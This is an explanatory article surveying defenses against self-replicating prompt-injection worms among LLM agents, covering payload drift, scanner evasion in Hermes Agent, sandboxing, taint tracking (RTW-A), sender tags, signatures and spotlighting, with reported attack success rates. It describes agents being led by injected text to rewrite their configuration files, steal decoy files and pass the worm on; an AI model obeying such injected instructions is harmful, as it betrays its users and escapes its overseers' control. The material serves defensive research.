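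In a single infection, the text comes straight from the agent that the researchers infected by hand, but further down a chain, the target receives a copy that another model has written. A model generates the text again word by word instead of duplicating it the way a computer copies a file. In these chains, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions about the configuration file became vaguer. The text changed even on the direct route, where the infected agent checked the target's copy against its own.

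When the worm spreads by link, an agent only has to reproduce the address. The next agent downloads the attacker's original page, so it doesn't inherit the previous agent's copying mistakes. Skill packages work the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that an essential instruction has a 0.95 probability of surviving each time a model writes out the payload. On the direct route, a model writes the payload out twice per hop, once to send it and once to save it. The probability that the instruction survives all ten rewrites over five hops is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. On the link route, the fifth agent reads the original page and writes the payload out once, so the probability is still 0.95.

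Drift is not a dependable defense, because attackers can prepare for it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes an automated system for writing payloads that survive summarizing. One model proposes a payload, a second summarizes or paraphrases it as an agent might, and a third judges whether the result would still work. The optimized payloads kept their purpose better than ordinary ones did, though their exact wording was still fragile. The paper gives no figures for this. If the trend holds, replication checks could miss payloads that still work, because the checks depend on the wording.

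### The consequence for replication checks

When the worm spreads through links or skills, an infected agent sends a pointer to the payload. A replication check that compares this short message with the long text it points to would find little overlap.

A 20-word message that recommends a link would score low against a 300-word payload even if all 20 words also appeared in the payload as one unbroken passage, an assumption that favors the check. ROUGE-L would be 2 × 20 / (300 + 20) = 0.125. METEOR would be about 0.07, because the message covers only a fifteenth of the payload, and BLEU would be nearly zero because the message is so short. DonkeyRail's formula turns these scores into a probability of about 0.001, far below its threshold of 0.5.

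This is an inference, since *AgentWorm* did not run a similarity check on the worm's messages. A check might do better if it compared the outgoing message with the earlier message that brought the infection, because both would contain the same link. But it would have to store old messages, since days can pass between the two, and it would raise a false alarm whenever an agent forwarded a useful link to a colleague.

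A check could also open every outgoing link and compare the page with the agent's configuration file. An infected agent will have saved the page's instructions in that file, so the two should overlap heavily. The check would have to download a page for each link, and an attacker's server could send it a different page from the one it sends to agents.

### A rule-based scanner in Hermes Agent

If the outgoing message shows few signs of an attack, a defender can inspect the skill before the agent installs it. Hermes Agent does this with a scanner that has more than 65 rules. Its developer, Nous Research, lists data theft, prompt injection and destructive commands among the threats the scanner checks for. A user can override a milder warning, but the software refuses to install a skill that the scanner rates as dangerous.

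The AgentWorm researchers tested their worm on Hermes to see whether it depended on something specific to OpenClaw. Hermes's scanner blocked all three original payloads on every attempt, so a static test using only those payloads would have given it a perfect score. After the researchers adapted the payloads, the scanner detected none of them. The scanner matches patterns in the text, while the agent acts on the text's meaning, so an instruction with the same meaning in a different form can get through.

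In 60 trials on Minimax-M2.5, the adapted worm succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. *AgentWorm* gives two reasons for the lower rate. One of the adapted tasks made the agent more cautious. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when a conversation calls for it, so the harmful task no longer ran automatically at the start of each session. That loading rule exists mainly to save tokens, but it seems to have done more against the adapted worm than the security scanner, which let every adapted payload through.

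The scanner still has some value because attackers must do extra work to adapt to it, and it stops those who don't. The paper doesn't report how much work the adaptation took.

Nous Research has since added support for an optional second scanner, made by NVIDIA, which prints its findings and lets the installation continue. Elsewhere in its product, the company uses pattern rules to block dangerous commands. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a work machine* calls these rules "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent" and recommends that users who need protection from a hostile agent run it in an isolated environment.

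Scanners have missed harmful skills outside the laboratory too. ClawHub began screening the skills people publish after several malicious campaigns in early 2026. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. The skills stole data or served financial schemes, and Unit 42 does not describe any as spreading from agent to agent. But they show that an attacker can get a harmful skill onto the marketplace, the step the AgentWorm trials skipped.

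### Restricting commands and isolating the agent

Written safety rules in the agent's files, which rely on the model's judgment, lowered the worm's success rate but didn't stop it. OpenClaw ships with two controls that work outside the model. *AgentWorm* tested each control in 180 trials across four of the five models.

| Stage of the infection | No control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
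| Agent saves the payload | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agent carries out the harmful task | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent passes the infection on | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 |

The first control restricts the commands an agent may run, either to a short list of harmless ones or to none. This blocked all three harmful tasks, because each needed a forbidden command. However, OpenClaw edits files and sends messages through separate tools that the restriction doesn't cover, so agents still saved the payload and passed it on almost as often as before.

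The paper counts an infection only if the harmful task runs, so the worm's overall success rate under this control is zero, even though 70% of the targets passed the worm on. If the attacker later switched to a harmful task that needs no forbidden command, those agents could spread it.

Kimi-K2.5 showed a similar pattern with no control applied. It carried out the harmful task in 48% of trials but passed the infection on in 55%, so some agents refused the task and still spread the worm. A filter that checks only for harmful actions would miss those cases.

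The second control is a sandbox, an environment where the agent's tools work on a separate set of files. When a sandboxed agent edits AGENTS.md, only an isolated copy changes, and the next session loads the original. In the trials, no sandboxed agent stayed infected or passed the infection on, regardless of the worm's route or wording. Because a sandbox doesn't have to detect an attack, rewording the payload doesn't help the attacker.

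The researchers measured the zero for spreading in a new chat after the infection, so an agent might still forward a payload within the conversation where it received it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* gives some reason to expect this, because its worm could still spread, though not persist, after file writing was turned off in one agent framework. A sandbox may therefore clean an agent at every restart but still let a worm spread through a fast chain of messages.

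The result also depends on the sandbox settings. According to OpenClaw's *Workspace access*, a sandbox keeps the agent's real files out of reach by default, but the owner can make them writable. An edit to AGENTS.md would then presumably reach the original file, and the worm would persist as before. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the feature "not a perfect security boundary" and notes that tools with special permission run outside the sandbox.

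Isolation also has practical drawbacks. OpenClaw's sandbox has no network access by default, so an agent that needs to download something fails until its owner changes the setting. If edits never reach the real configuration file, later sessions lose even the ones the user wanted. Restricting commands can take up users' time. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and then loosened the setting.

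Few people seem to use either control. The AgentWorm researchers collected OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub and could parse 82 of them. None enabled the sandbox, and only three of them restricted commands, while 51 required a login to reach the agent. A login does not stop this worm, because it arrives through chats that the agent has already joined.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the files were templates or backups, and people who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. The researchers also searched for the sandbox under a different setting name from the one in a September 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Configuration*. If the name in that copy was already in use when they searched, they could have missed some sandboxes. Still, the same document lists the sandbox as off by default, and most people leave defaults alone, so the true share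 using it is probably low.

### Tracking text from a write to a later read

A sandbox separates the agent from all of its saved files, which is more than stopping the worm requires. The worm depends on untrusted text leaving the model, being saved in a file and later being read back in. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, published in May 2026, proposes a defense called RTW-A that watches for this sequence and breaks it, leaving the agent's other file access in place. The paper calls this temporal re-entry control.

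The paper tested a worm on three agent frameworks, which it does not name because their developers are still working on fixes. In each framework, a single message started a chain of three hops without human help. The agents wake up on a schedule and reread their task list, so a payload on that list gets another chance to take effect each time.

Ordinary permissions can't separate the worm's actions from legitimate ones, because the agent is allowed to write to its task list and allowed to read it. RTW-A therefore tracks the order of three events:

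W(f) → R(f) → A

W is a write that puts untrusted text into a file f. R is a later read that brings the file's contents back into the model's prompt. A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a command or changing a configuration file. The worm needs all three in this order, so the defense only has to prevent one of them.

The software around the model keeps the labels that make this possible. When the model reads text from an untrusted source, the software marks the session as contaminated. It marks every file that the model then writes as tainted, and the label stays with the file across restarts. The model cannot remove either label. The central rule is

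tainted file + read into the prompt + high-risk tools available → refuse the read

Suppose Ana's agent reads an infected message in a group chat on Monday and adds the payload to its task list. The software labels the list as tainted. When the agent runs again on Tuesday, the software does not load the list into the prompt, because the agent can still send messages. A separate program may still check the list for errors, as long as it returns only a short result such as an error code.

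Three further measures cover what this rule leaves open:

- The agent cannot edit its core configuration files while it is running. Only a signed update from an administrator can change them.
- The agent's notes go into a holding area. They become trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format, which has no room for free-form instructions.
- In a contaminated session, the agent may still summarize or classify text, but high-risk actions need approval or do not happen at all.

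The last measure matters most for text that comes straight from outside, such as a new email or web page. The rule about tainted files doesn't apply to this text because it reaches the model without passing through a file.

RTW-A blocked every attack chain that the researchers had demonstrated on the one framework where they installed it. They write that the agents could still do ordinary work. But they don't report how many trials they ran or how often the defense blocked something harmless, and they withheld their measurements of delay. RTW-A is therefore hard to compare with Virtual Donkey, for which there are published rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

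The paper also gives a proof that no payload can complete the sequence under RTW-A. The proof assumes that the software controls every relevant read and every high-risk action, that labels are never lost, and that the trusted files were clean at the start. It also assumes that the software refuses high-risk actions in a contaminated session. The actual design lets a user approve these actions, so the worm spreads if a user approves an infected message.

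RTW-A has an advantage over a replication check because it labels text by its source, not its wording. A paraphrased payload therefore gets the same label as an exact copy. A page that the agent reached through a link also gets this label, which should cover cases where the outgoing message contains only a pointer to the payload.

The drawback is that RTW-A treats all outside text as dangerous. An email assistant reads outside text in nearly every task, so someone who sends 30 assistant-written emails a day could face up to 30 approval requests, compared with one false warning every other day from Virtual Donkey. The requests add little work if the user already reviews each draft before sending it, but they would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to answer routine mail on its own.

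Skills would also be hard to use under RTW-A, which treats a downloaded file as untrusted from the start. An agent that loaded a new skill would lose its high-risk tools until something outside the model cleared the skill. The paper lists possible ways to clear a file, including a trusted signature, an automatic check and a user's approval. An automatic check would have to judge whether written instructions are safe to follow, which the scanner in Hermes failed to do.

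## LLM Tagging, a label naming the agent that wrote a message

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, which uses a much simpler label than RTW-A's. The system puts an agent's name in front of its message before passing the message to the next agent.

In a travel-planning system, for example, a message might begin with "[Hotel Finder]:". The tag should lead the next model to treat what follows as information from another agent, rather than as commands from the user, and to carry on with the user's task. Tagging also works with models that developers can access only through a company's API.

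The tag doesn't force the model to draw that inference. In the earlier notation, the model now computes F(p ‖ name ‖ d) instead of F(p ‖ d). The payload in d is unchanged, and the name only adds a few tokens to the same sequence. Lee and Tiwari point out that ordinary injections can succeed even when the developer introduces the text as the user's latest email.

The tag also identifies only the last agent to write the message. Suppose an agent called Reader opens a stranger's email and copies the payload into its summary. The next agent receives the payload under Reader's name, and if that agent copies it too, the third agent sees only the second agent's name. Neither tag shows that the payload came from a stranger. RTW-A avoids this because its label follows the text from the original source.

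### The 2024 experiments

Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to run chains of agents with full or partial message histories. They combined 120 user instructions with attacks to make 360 instruction–attack pairs. Once infected, GPT-4o was more dangerous than GPT-3.5 because it carried out the malicious prompts more efficiently.

They tested tagging alone and together with older defenses, which developers had designed for injections in web pages and other tool results. Three of these worked well as partners:

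- Marking here puts a special symbol into other agents' text.
- The instruction defense adds a rule that the model must never modify the user's instructions.
- The sandwich defense puts the user's instructions around another agent's message. A later version in *RAISED* (2026) repeats the task after every tool result, so the task is the last thing the model reads before it writes.

| Defense | Attack success without tagging | Attack success with tagging |
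|---|---|---|
| Marking | 0% at first, 76% against an adapted attack | 0% |
| Instruction defense | 76% or more | 3% |
| Sandwich defense | Nearly 100% | 16% |

LLM Tagging alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Marking alone stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari revised the payload to neutralize the symbol. It was still the best single defense after that.

Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. The pattern is still worth explaining because the label did almost nothing alone, but adding it to three weak defenses seemed to make them strong.

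### Why combinations might work

If the defenses worked independently, adding tagging should have made little difference. Assume that nearly every attack succeeds with no defense. Tagging then lets through about 95% of attacks and marking lets through 76%, so together they should let through

0.95 × 0.76 ≈ 0.72

or 72%. The experiment found 0%. The same calculation predicts at least 72% for the instruction defense and something over 90% for the sandwich defense, compared with 3% and 16% in the experiment. The defenses must therefore interact in some way.

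One plausible explanation is that the tag identifies who wrote a message, and the instruction defense gives the model a rule for using that information. The rule is to protect the user's instructions, but a payload can imitate the user, and the tag helps the model work out which instructions are real. A tag alone doesn't specify what one agent may ask of another.

This fits marking less well, since marking doesn't supply a rule either. Perhaps the two labels cover different parts of the message. A tag appears only at the start, so a payload further down can imitate the end of the message and the start of a new user turn. Marks run through the whole text, which makes this imitation harder.

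It's also possible that the combinations only defeated this particular payload, which imitates a user who interrupts and changes the task. Lee and Tiwari adapted the payload to get past marking, but they describe no similar attempt against marking and tagging together. Marking alone also had a 0% result before they adapted the payload, so the 0% for the combination is weak evidence that it would withstand an adapted attack.

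A better test would compare the real tag with a meaningless prefix of the same length and with a wrong name. If the meaningless prefix worked equally well, the model would not be using the information about the author. The test would also need a new attack for each combination. The 2024 comparison did neither, so it shows that the combinations worked against the attacks it used, but not why.

Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that prompts generated by an algorithm can bypass such defenses. That warning looks more serious now than in 2024, because OpenAI's GPT-Red far outperformed human attackers against the same model.

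### Labels on newer models

Han (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Envelope Layer* on five recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The models ran in OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attacking agent used A2A, a standard protocol for communication between agents, to ask the target to install a tool that would steal a decoy file.

Han compared two labels. The weak label stated only that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label also identified the sender as another agent and warned that the content was untrusted. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) explained the strong label. In another condition, the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user.

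The table gives the share of attempts in which the model failed to refuse, including those that the agent's other safeguards then stopped. Each figure comes from 100 attempts.

| Agent software | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, attacker claims to be the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes Agent | Not measured | 72% | 34% | 52% |

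The weak label helped somewhat, and the strong label helped much more. This supports the idea that a label needs a rule to go with it. But the strong label differed from the weak one in three ways, so Han's results can't separate the effect of the warning from the effects of the sender's identity and the system prompt.

The size of the weak label's benefit is also uncertain. Han measured the unlabeled condition at a different time from the others, and its results can vary a lot. On OpenClaw, the attack stole the file in 73% of unlabeled attempts, compared with 35% in an earlier study with the same attack. That gap is larger than the weak label's effect. When Han later alternated the conditions within a single day, having no label was again the worst option, so the weak label does seem to help.

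On Claude Code, one false line raised failures to refuse under the strong label from 13% to 52%, undoing much of the label's benefit. The rate under the weak label with the same false line was about the same, at 49%. On OpenClaw, the line made no clear difference. The three programs arrange the model's input differently and have different safeguards, so it's hard to tell which feature protected OpenClaw.

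The choice of model mattered at least as much. Under the strong label, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each refused all 60 attempts. The false line raised their failure rates to only 10%, but it raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 62% to 95%. A company that tested its labels on one model would learn little about how well they work on another.

The false line was fixed, not refined through repeated attempts to beat the label, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The attack also didn't copy itself, so Han's figures measure only the first step of an infection, in which an agent obeys a message from another agent. They don't measure whether the agent would pass the message on.

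An earlier test on phone agents supports the same conclusion. *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (2025) combined origin labels with an instruction to obey only authorized sources. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 7.1% in one case and from 62.5% to 12.5% in another. A rule without labels seems weaker, judging by the written safety rules in *AgentWorm*.

### A correct label can still fail

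LLM Tagging gives the next agent a true statement about who wrote the message. The defense works only if the model gives that statement more weight than everything in the payload.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate whether the model was treating a piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or its own reasoning. When they put text written in a user's style inside the official tags for tool results, the probes still classified it as user text with 76% to 88% probability in all four open models they tested.

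Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a secret file, and the success rate rose from 2% for the commands that registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most.

The probes also responded to plain statements about authorship. Templates that declared the text to be from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by user score. The tag in LLM Tagging is also a plain statement about authorship, so it may well influence the model. But an attacker can put a competing statement inside the message, closer to the command, and the model can't reliably distinguish it from the one the system wrote.

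Two experiments on ordinary collaboration disagree about how much labels matter. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) relabeled another agent's answer as the model's own earlier answer, without changing a word. This shifted models toward that answer by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, depending on the model. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so for a model evenly split between two answers, the new label would raise the probability of the relabeled one from 50% to between 68% and 79%.

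Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, found that labeling a message's source had almost no effect. They gave models a wrong answer from another agent, along with enough evidence to find the right one. They labeled the wrong answer as a teammate's work or as unverified tool output, or gave it no label. On the larger of their two question sets, models abandoned their correct answers about equally often in all three conditions. An explicit instruction to put the evidence first didn't help either.

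The content of the messages may explain why Han's warning worked and this one didn't. Han's attacker asked for something suspicious, so a warning could make the model more likely to refuse. Gong and colleagues used wrong answers that looked like normal work. If so, labels would be least useful against payloads that look routine. Copying a paragraph into the next message looks far more routine than installing an unknown tool, so a label might stop the harmful task more often than it stops the spread. None of these experiments tested that directly.

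A memory can also outweigh a label. Han tested agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without a record of one earlier task of the same kind. On Claude Code with the strong label, the model failed to refuse in 10% of attempts without a memory, 80% when the memory recorded a success, and 0% when it recorded a failure. Each condition had only 20 attempts, but the differences are very large. An agent that has already cooperated with an infected agent could store a similar record of success. In an earlier study, labeling the memory as untrusted made the models refuse every time, so developers should probably label memories as well as messages.

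Even a model that reads the tag perfectly cannot tell from it whether the sender is infected. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a compromised agent sends the payload through its normal channel. If Hotel Finder is infected, the payload still carries the correct tag, "[Hotel Finder]:".

A label that names another agent as the sender may help the attacker. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that some models refused a harmful command from a user or a document but carried it out when it came from another agent.

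Telling agents to ignore every instruction from another agent might work in a chain where each agent only polishes the previous agent's text. But in many systems a coordinator divides up the work and sends each agent its task, so agents following this rule would have nothing to do. The rule would have to specify which agents may ask for what, and an infected coordinator would still have broad permissions.

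### What a signature adds

A digital signature lets the receiver detect a forged name. The sending agent's software computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code with the matching public key. An attacker can't produce a valid code without the secret key, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody altered it on the way.

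A valid signature doesn't prove that a message is harmless. If the Hotel Finder agent is infected, its software signs the infected message like any other, and the signature check succeeds at every hop. *HDP* (2026), which proposes signed records of who authorized an agent's actions, acknowledges that its system doesn't prevent prompt injection at the level of meaning.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the sender is authorized to make a request. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a university course, where the instructor's agent is allowed to announce a new deadline but a student's agent is not. Both could sign their messages correctly, so the receiver needs a separate list of permissions to tell which agent is authorized.

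Han argues that verifying senders would rule out the forgery in the experiment, but this holds only if the attacker has to pass as the user to the software that checks signatures. The false claim was a line inside the message, and another agent could validly sign a message containing that line. The software would identify the real sender, but the model would still read the false claim. To prevent the forgery from working, the software would have to add a sender label, which the model might ignore, or block the requested action itself.

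In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report much better results for signatures. They tested a six-agent system that analyzes financial documents, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each message carried a signature and a record of the agents that had contributed to it, and receivers quarantined unsigned messages. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time without signatures and 2.8% with them. Signing added 3 milliseconds per message.

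According to the paper, the drop happened because attackers can't forge a valid signature for injected instructions. That would explain why messages from impostors failed. But one attack in the test uses a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, and that agent wouldn't need to forge a signature. Signing also left attacks through documents and tool results at 43%, so agents could still become infected and then send validly signed messages.

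The average is hard to explain too. The 31% is an average over four types of attack, one of which uses very long messages to crowd out the receiver's instructions and succeeded 28% of the time. Paul and Nandy don't list it among the attacks that signing prevents. If that attack had still succeeded 28% of the time and the other three had never succeeded, the average would be 7%, not 2.8%. The test may have delivered many of its payloads as unsigned messages, in which case the result is a good measure of protection against impostors but a poor guide to how well signing stops a self-replicating prompt.

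The record of contributors could be more useful against a worm than the signature. If the record also covered outside sources, software could detect that a message from Hotel Finder drew on a stranger's email and restrict what the next agent may do with the message, much as RTW-A does for files. The signature would stop an attacker from changing the record undetected. However, the check that Paul and Nandy describe only rejects messages that lack a valid signature.

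After an outbreak has started, a defender could also use signed messages to trace the infection back from agent to agent, and then cancel the infected agents' keys so that others reject their messages. Few systems could do this today. *HDP* cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agent systems, in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

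## Spotlighting, marks that show which text is untrusted

Spotlighting alters the untrusted text itself, unlike a tag, which leaves the message after it unchanged. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) introduced three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In each version, software transforms the text before the model reads it. The system prompt describes the transformation and forbids the model from following instructions in the transformed text.

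### One sentence, three methods

Suppose an outside email contains the sentence "The meeting moves to Tuesday at noon".

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting moves to Tuesday at noon>>` |
| Marking | `The^meeting^moves^to^Tuesday^at^noon` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZXMgdG8gVHVlc2RheSBhdCBub29u` |

Delimiting adds almost no work for the model, which only has to track where the data begins and ends. However, an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them inside the email. Hines and colleagues included delimiting for comparison and advise against using it.

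Marking puts a symbol in every gap between words, so a sentence from the middle of a long email still looks different from the user's request. GPT-3.5 Turbo read text marked this way with no loss of quality on four standard tests of reading and language, but the method may not suit program code. Marking works better if the attacker can't predict the symbol, so Hines and colleagues suggest a new random one for each run. Drawing five characters from a set of 20 gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible marks.

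Encoding is the most difficult method for the model, which has to decode the text before using it. The example uses base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 characters, which makes the sentence a third longer. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than on plain text and sometimes made up content, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

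### The 2024 experiments

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003) summarized the documents or answered questions about them.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized documents without a defense, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Telling the model not to follow the document's instructions barely helped on its own. Delimiting cut the success rate by about half, marking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. When the same model answered questions, the rate was 8.0% with marking and 1.8% with encoding. For GPT-4 with marking, it was 1.0%.

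Encoding's strong results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had trouble reading encoded text. The 0% attack success rate may partly reflect this, because a model that can't read a document properly can't reliably follow the instructions hidden in it.

The scoring was also lenient if the results are applied to worms, because an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task entirely. If the model wrote a proper summary and added the keyword, the attack counted as a failure. A self-replicating prompt could succeed with that mixed result, since a Morris II draft contains a normal message as well as the payload. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser measure of success.

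### Deployment and later results

Microsoft announced spotlighting at its Build conference in 2025 as a feature of Prompt Shields, a set of filters for models on its Foundry platform. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature uses base64 encoding, is still a preview and is off by default. It increases the number of tokens, can push large documents over the size limit, and occasionally leads the model to mention the encoding when users haven't asked about it.

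In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested their own version of spotlighting, which inserts a special token every eight characters. They used three automated methods to write attacks that make the model leak private data, optimizing the attacks against models without the defense.

| Model | Success without spotlighting | Success with spotlighting |
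|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82–98% | 0–3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88–99% | 3–33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97–100% | 13–75% |

The test on Gemini 2.0 used calendar entries instead of emails, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the weaker result. When the attack methods could optimize against spotlighting, they succeeded 65% to 82% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash had near-perfect scores, but as a side effect it often returned an empty answer under two of the three attack methods, in 44% and 68% of cases.

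Shi and colleagues found that the inserted tokens worked mainly by breaking the attack's words into unusual pieces. Spotlighting is meant to show the model where text came from, but if this finding is right, the model was not using the mark that way. The researchers expect the method to work poorly in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

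Three papers tested spotlighting on other models. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested delimiting against a standard attack. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested spotlighting against injections that blend in with the document's subject. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested it against attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it.

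| Attack | Model | Success without spotlighting | Success with spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Standard | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Standard | Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Camouflaged | Claude Haiku | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Camouflaged | Llama | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Camouflaged | Gemini | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Task tampering | DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |
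| Task tampering | Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| Task tampering | Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Task tampering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |

The rate fell by more than a third in only two of the ten cases. One of those was Claude Haiku, where successes fell from 13 to 6 in 90 attempts, so chance may have played a part. In the test of delimiting, repeating the user's request worked better on all three models.

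These results differ greatly from the 2024 ones, probably mainly because the attacks are different. An order to drop everything and print one word is easy to tell apart from a document once marking makes the document look different. A camouflaged instruction is harder to distinguish because it reads like part of the document, which the model is supposed to use.

### Whether training can make a mark binding

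The model can ignore a mark, just as it can ignore a tag. That is why marking could stop every attack at first and then let 76% through after Lee and Tiwari revised their payload.

Hines and colleagues compare language models to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. Putting the tones at a different frequency kept voices from triggering them by accident, but people learned to imitate the tones and made free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel, so Hines and colleagues don't consider spotlighting perfectly secure.

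Developers can train a model to treat text according to its marks, and to some extent they already do. They train every major chat model with special tags that separate the user's words from tool results and from the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues, whose probes had shown that style can override these tags, also tested the tags with attacks. They put text that imitated a model's private reasoning into a web page, which reached the agent correctly tagged as a tool result. These attacks succeeded 56% to 70% of the time, while the rate for ordinary injections mostly stayed at 2% or below. In a related chat test, changing the style of the fake reasoning while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

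Ye and colleagues conclude that training has mostly taught models to recognize known attacks rather than to track who is speaking. Shi and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.5 fit this. Google trained that model on many examples of injections paired with safe responses, without a noticeable loss of general ability. Old attacks that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But a new attack optimized against Gemini 2.5 still succeeded up to 94.6% of the time in the calendar test.

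Another method, ISE, adds a signal to the internal representation of each token to show which part of the prompt it belongs to, so an attacker can't type a false mark. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) tested ISE on Llama 3 8B, a small model, with attacks placed directly in the prompt. The untrained model resisted 19% of them on average and the ISE version resisted 67%, but ISE's rate ranged from 23% to 91% depending on the attack. The paper's own method, which trains the model to reason about each instruction before answering, reached 95%.

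*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 464 participants. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, and the differences had more to do with model family and training than with general capability. But every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Training makes a model more likely to ignore instructions in marked text, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

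### A marked document and three agents

Marks would protect only the agent that reads the marked text, even if its model always respected them. For example, a company might have an agent called Reader that summarizes outside documents, one called Planner that decides what to do about them, and one called Sender that writes to customers.

A supplier's document contains the sentence about the meeting and, further down, a payload. The software marks the document, so Reader receives "The^meeting^moves^to^Tuesday^at^noon". Reader then writes "The meeting is now at noon on Tuesday", with normal spaces. The marks are lost because they were in the document's text and Reader has written new text.

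If Reader resisted the payload, no harm is done. If it obeyed, the summary also contains a copy of the payload, again with normal spaces. Planner receives the summary as an ordinary message from another agent. Planner and Sender both have less protection than Reader had.

Copying the symbols along with the words would not help much, because Planner's system prompt may not explain them. If the software picks a random symbol for each run, Planner's prompt describes a different one.

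Suppose an agent obeys an unmarked payload half the time and a marked one 5% of the time. If the software marks only the original document, the payload gets through all three agents with probability 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. If it marks the text again before each agent reads it, the probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125, a hundred times lower.

The surrounding software has to do this marking. Reader can't be relied on to mark its own summary, because the payload may have just taken it over. The software could easily mark every message between agents, but Planner would then ignore its coordinator's instructions too. The software therefore has to know which messages contain outside material and mark only those.

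### Why the wording doesn't reveal the origin

The text itself no longer holds that information. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this semantic laundering. Let T(t) be the set of restrictions attached to a text t, and let φ be a rewriting of it, such as a summary or a translation. Laundering happens when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

which means that the rewritten text has lost some of the restrictions, although it still carries the content. In the paper's example, a note about a bug in the confidential "Project Titan" becomes a note about a "flagship project" and then simply "Improved login security". A filter that looks for the word "Titan" would catch the first version and miss the last.

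*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that if an earlier step discards the information about where a text came from, checking the wording later can't recover it. The system has to record the origin when it writes the text.

A single agent can also lose track of where text came from. When a long session fills a coding agent's memory, the agent summarizes the conversation and discards the original. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine coding agents. Five of them first turned the conversation into plain text, with written labels as the only record of who had said what. In these five, a false approval planted in an outside document entered the summary as the user's own statement 87% to 100% of the time. The other four, which include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, stored each message's source in a separate data field, and the attack never worked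 on them.

In these cases, the summarizing model accurately recorded a line that looked like it came from the user. Adding an instruction to beware of injections stopped only 13% to 25% of the attacks. A program that compared the summary with the user's actual messages caught 77%, but wrongly downgraded 2% of the legitimate content.

### Labels that pass from text to text

A stricter approach, which RTW-A applies to files, keeps the label outside the text and makes it hereditary. Software gives each text a trust level, and anything a model writes gets the lowest level of everything the model read:

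trust(output) = min(trust(x₁), trust(x₂), …, trust(xₙ))

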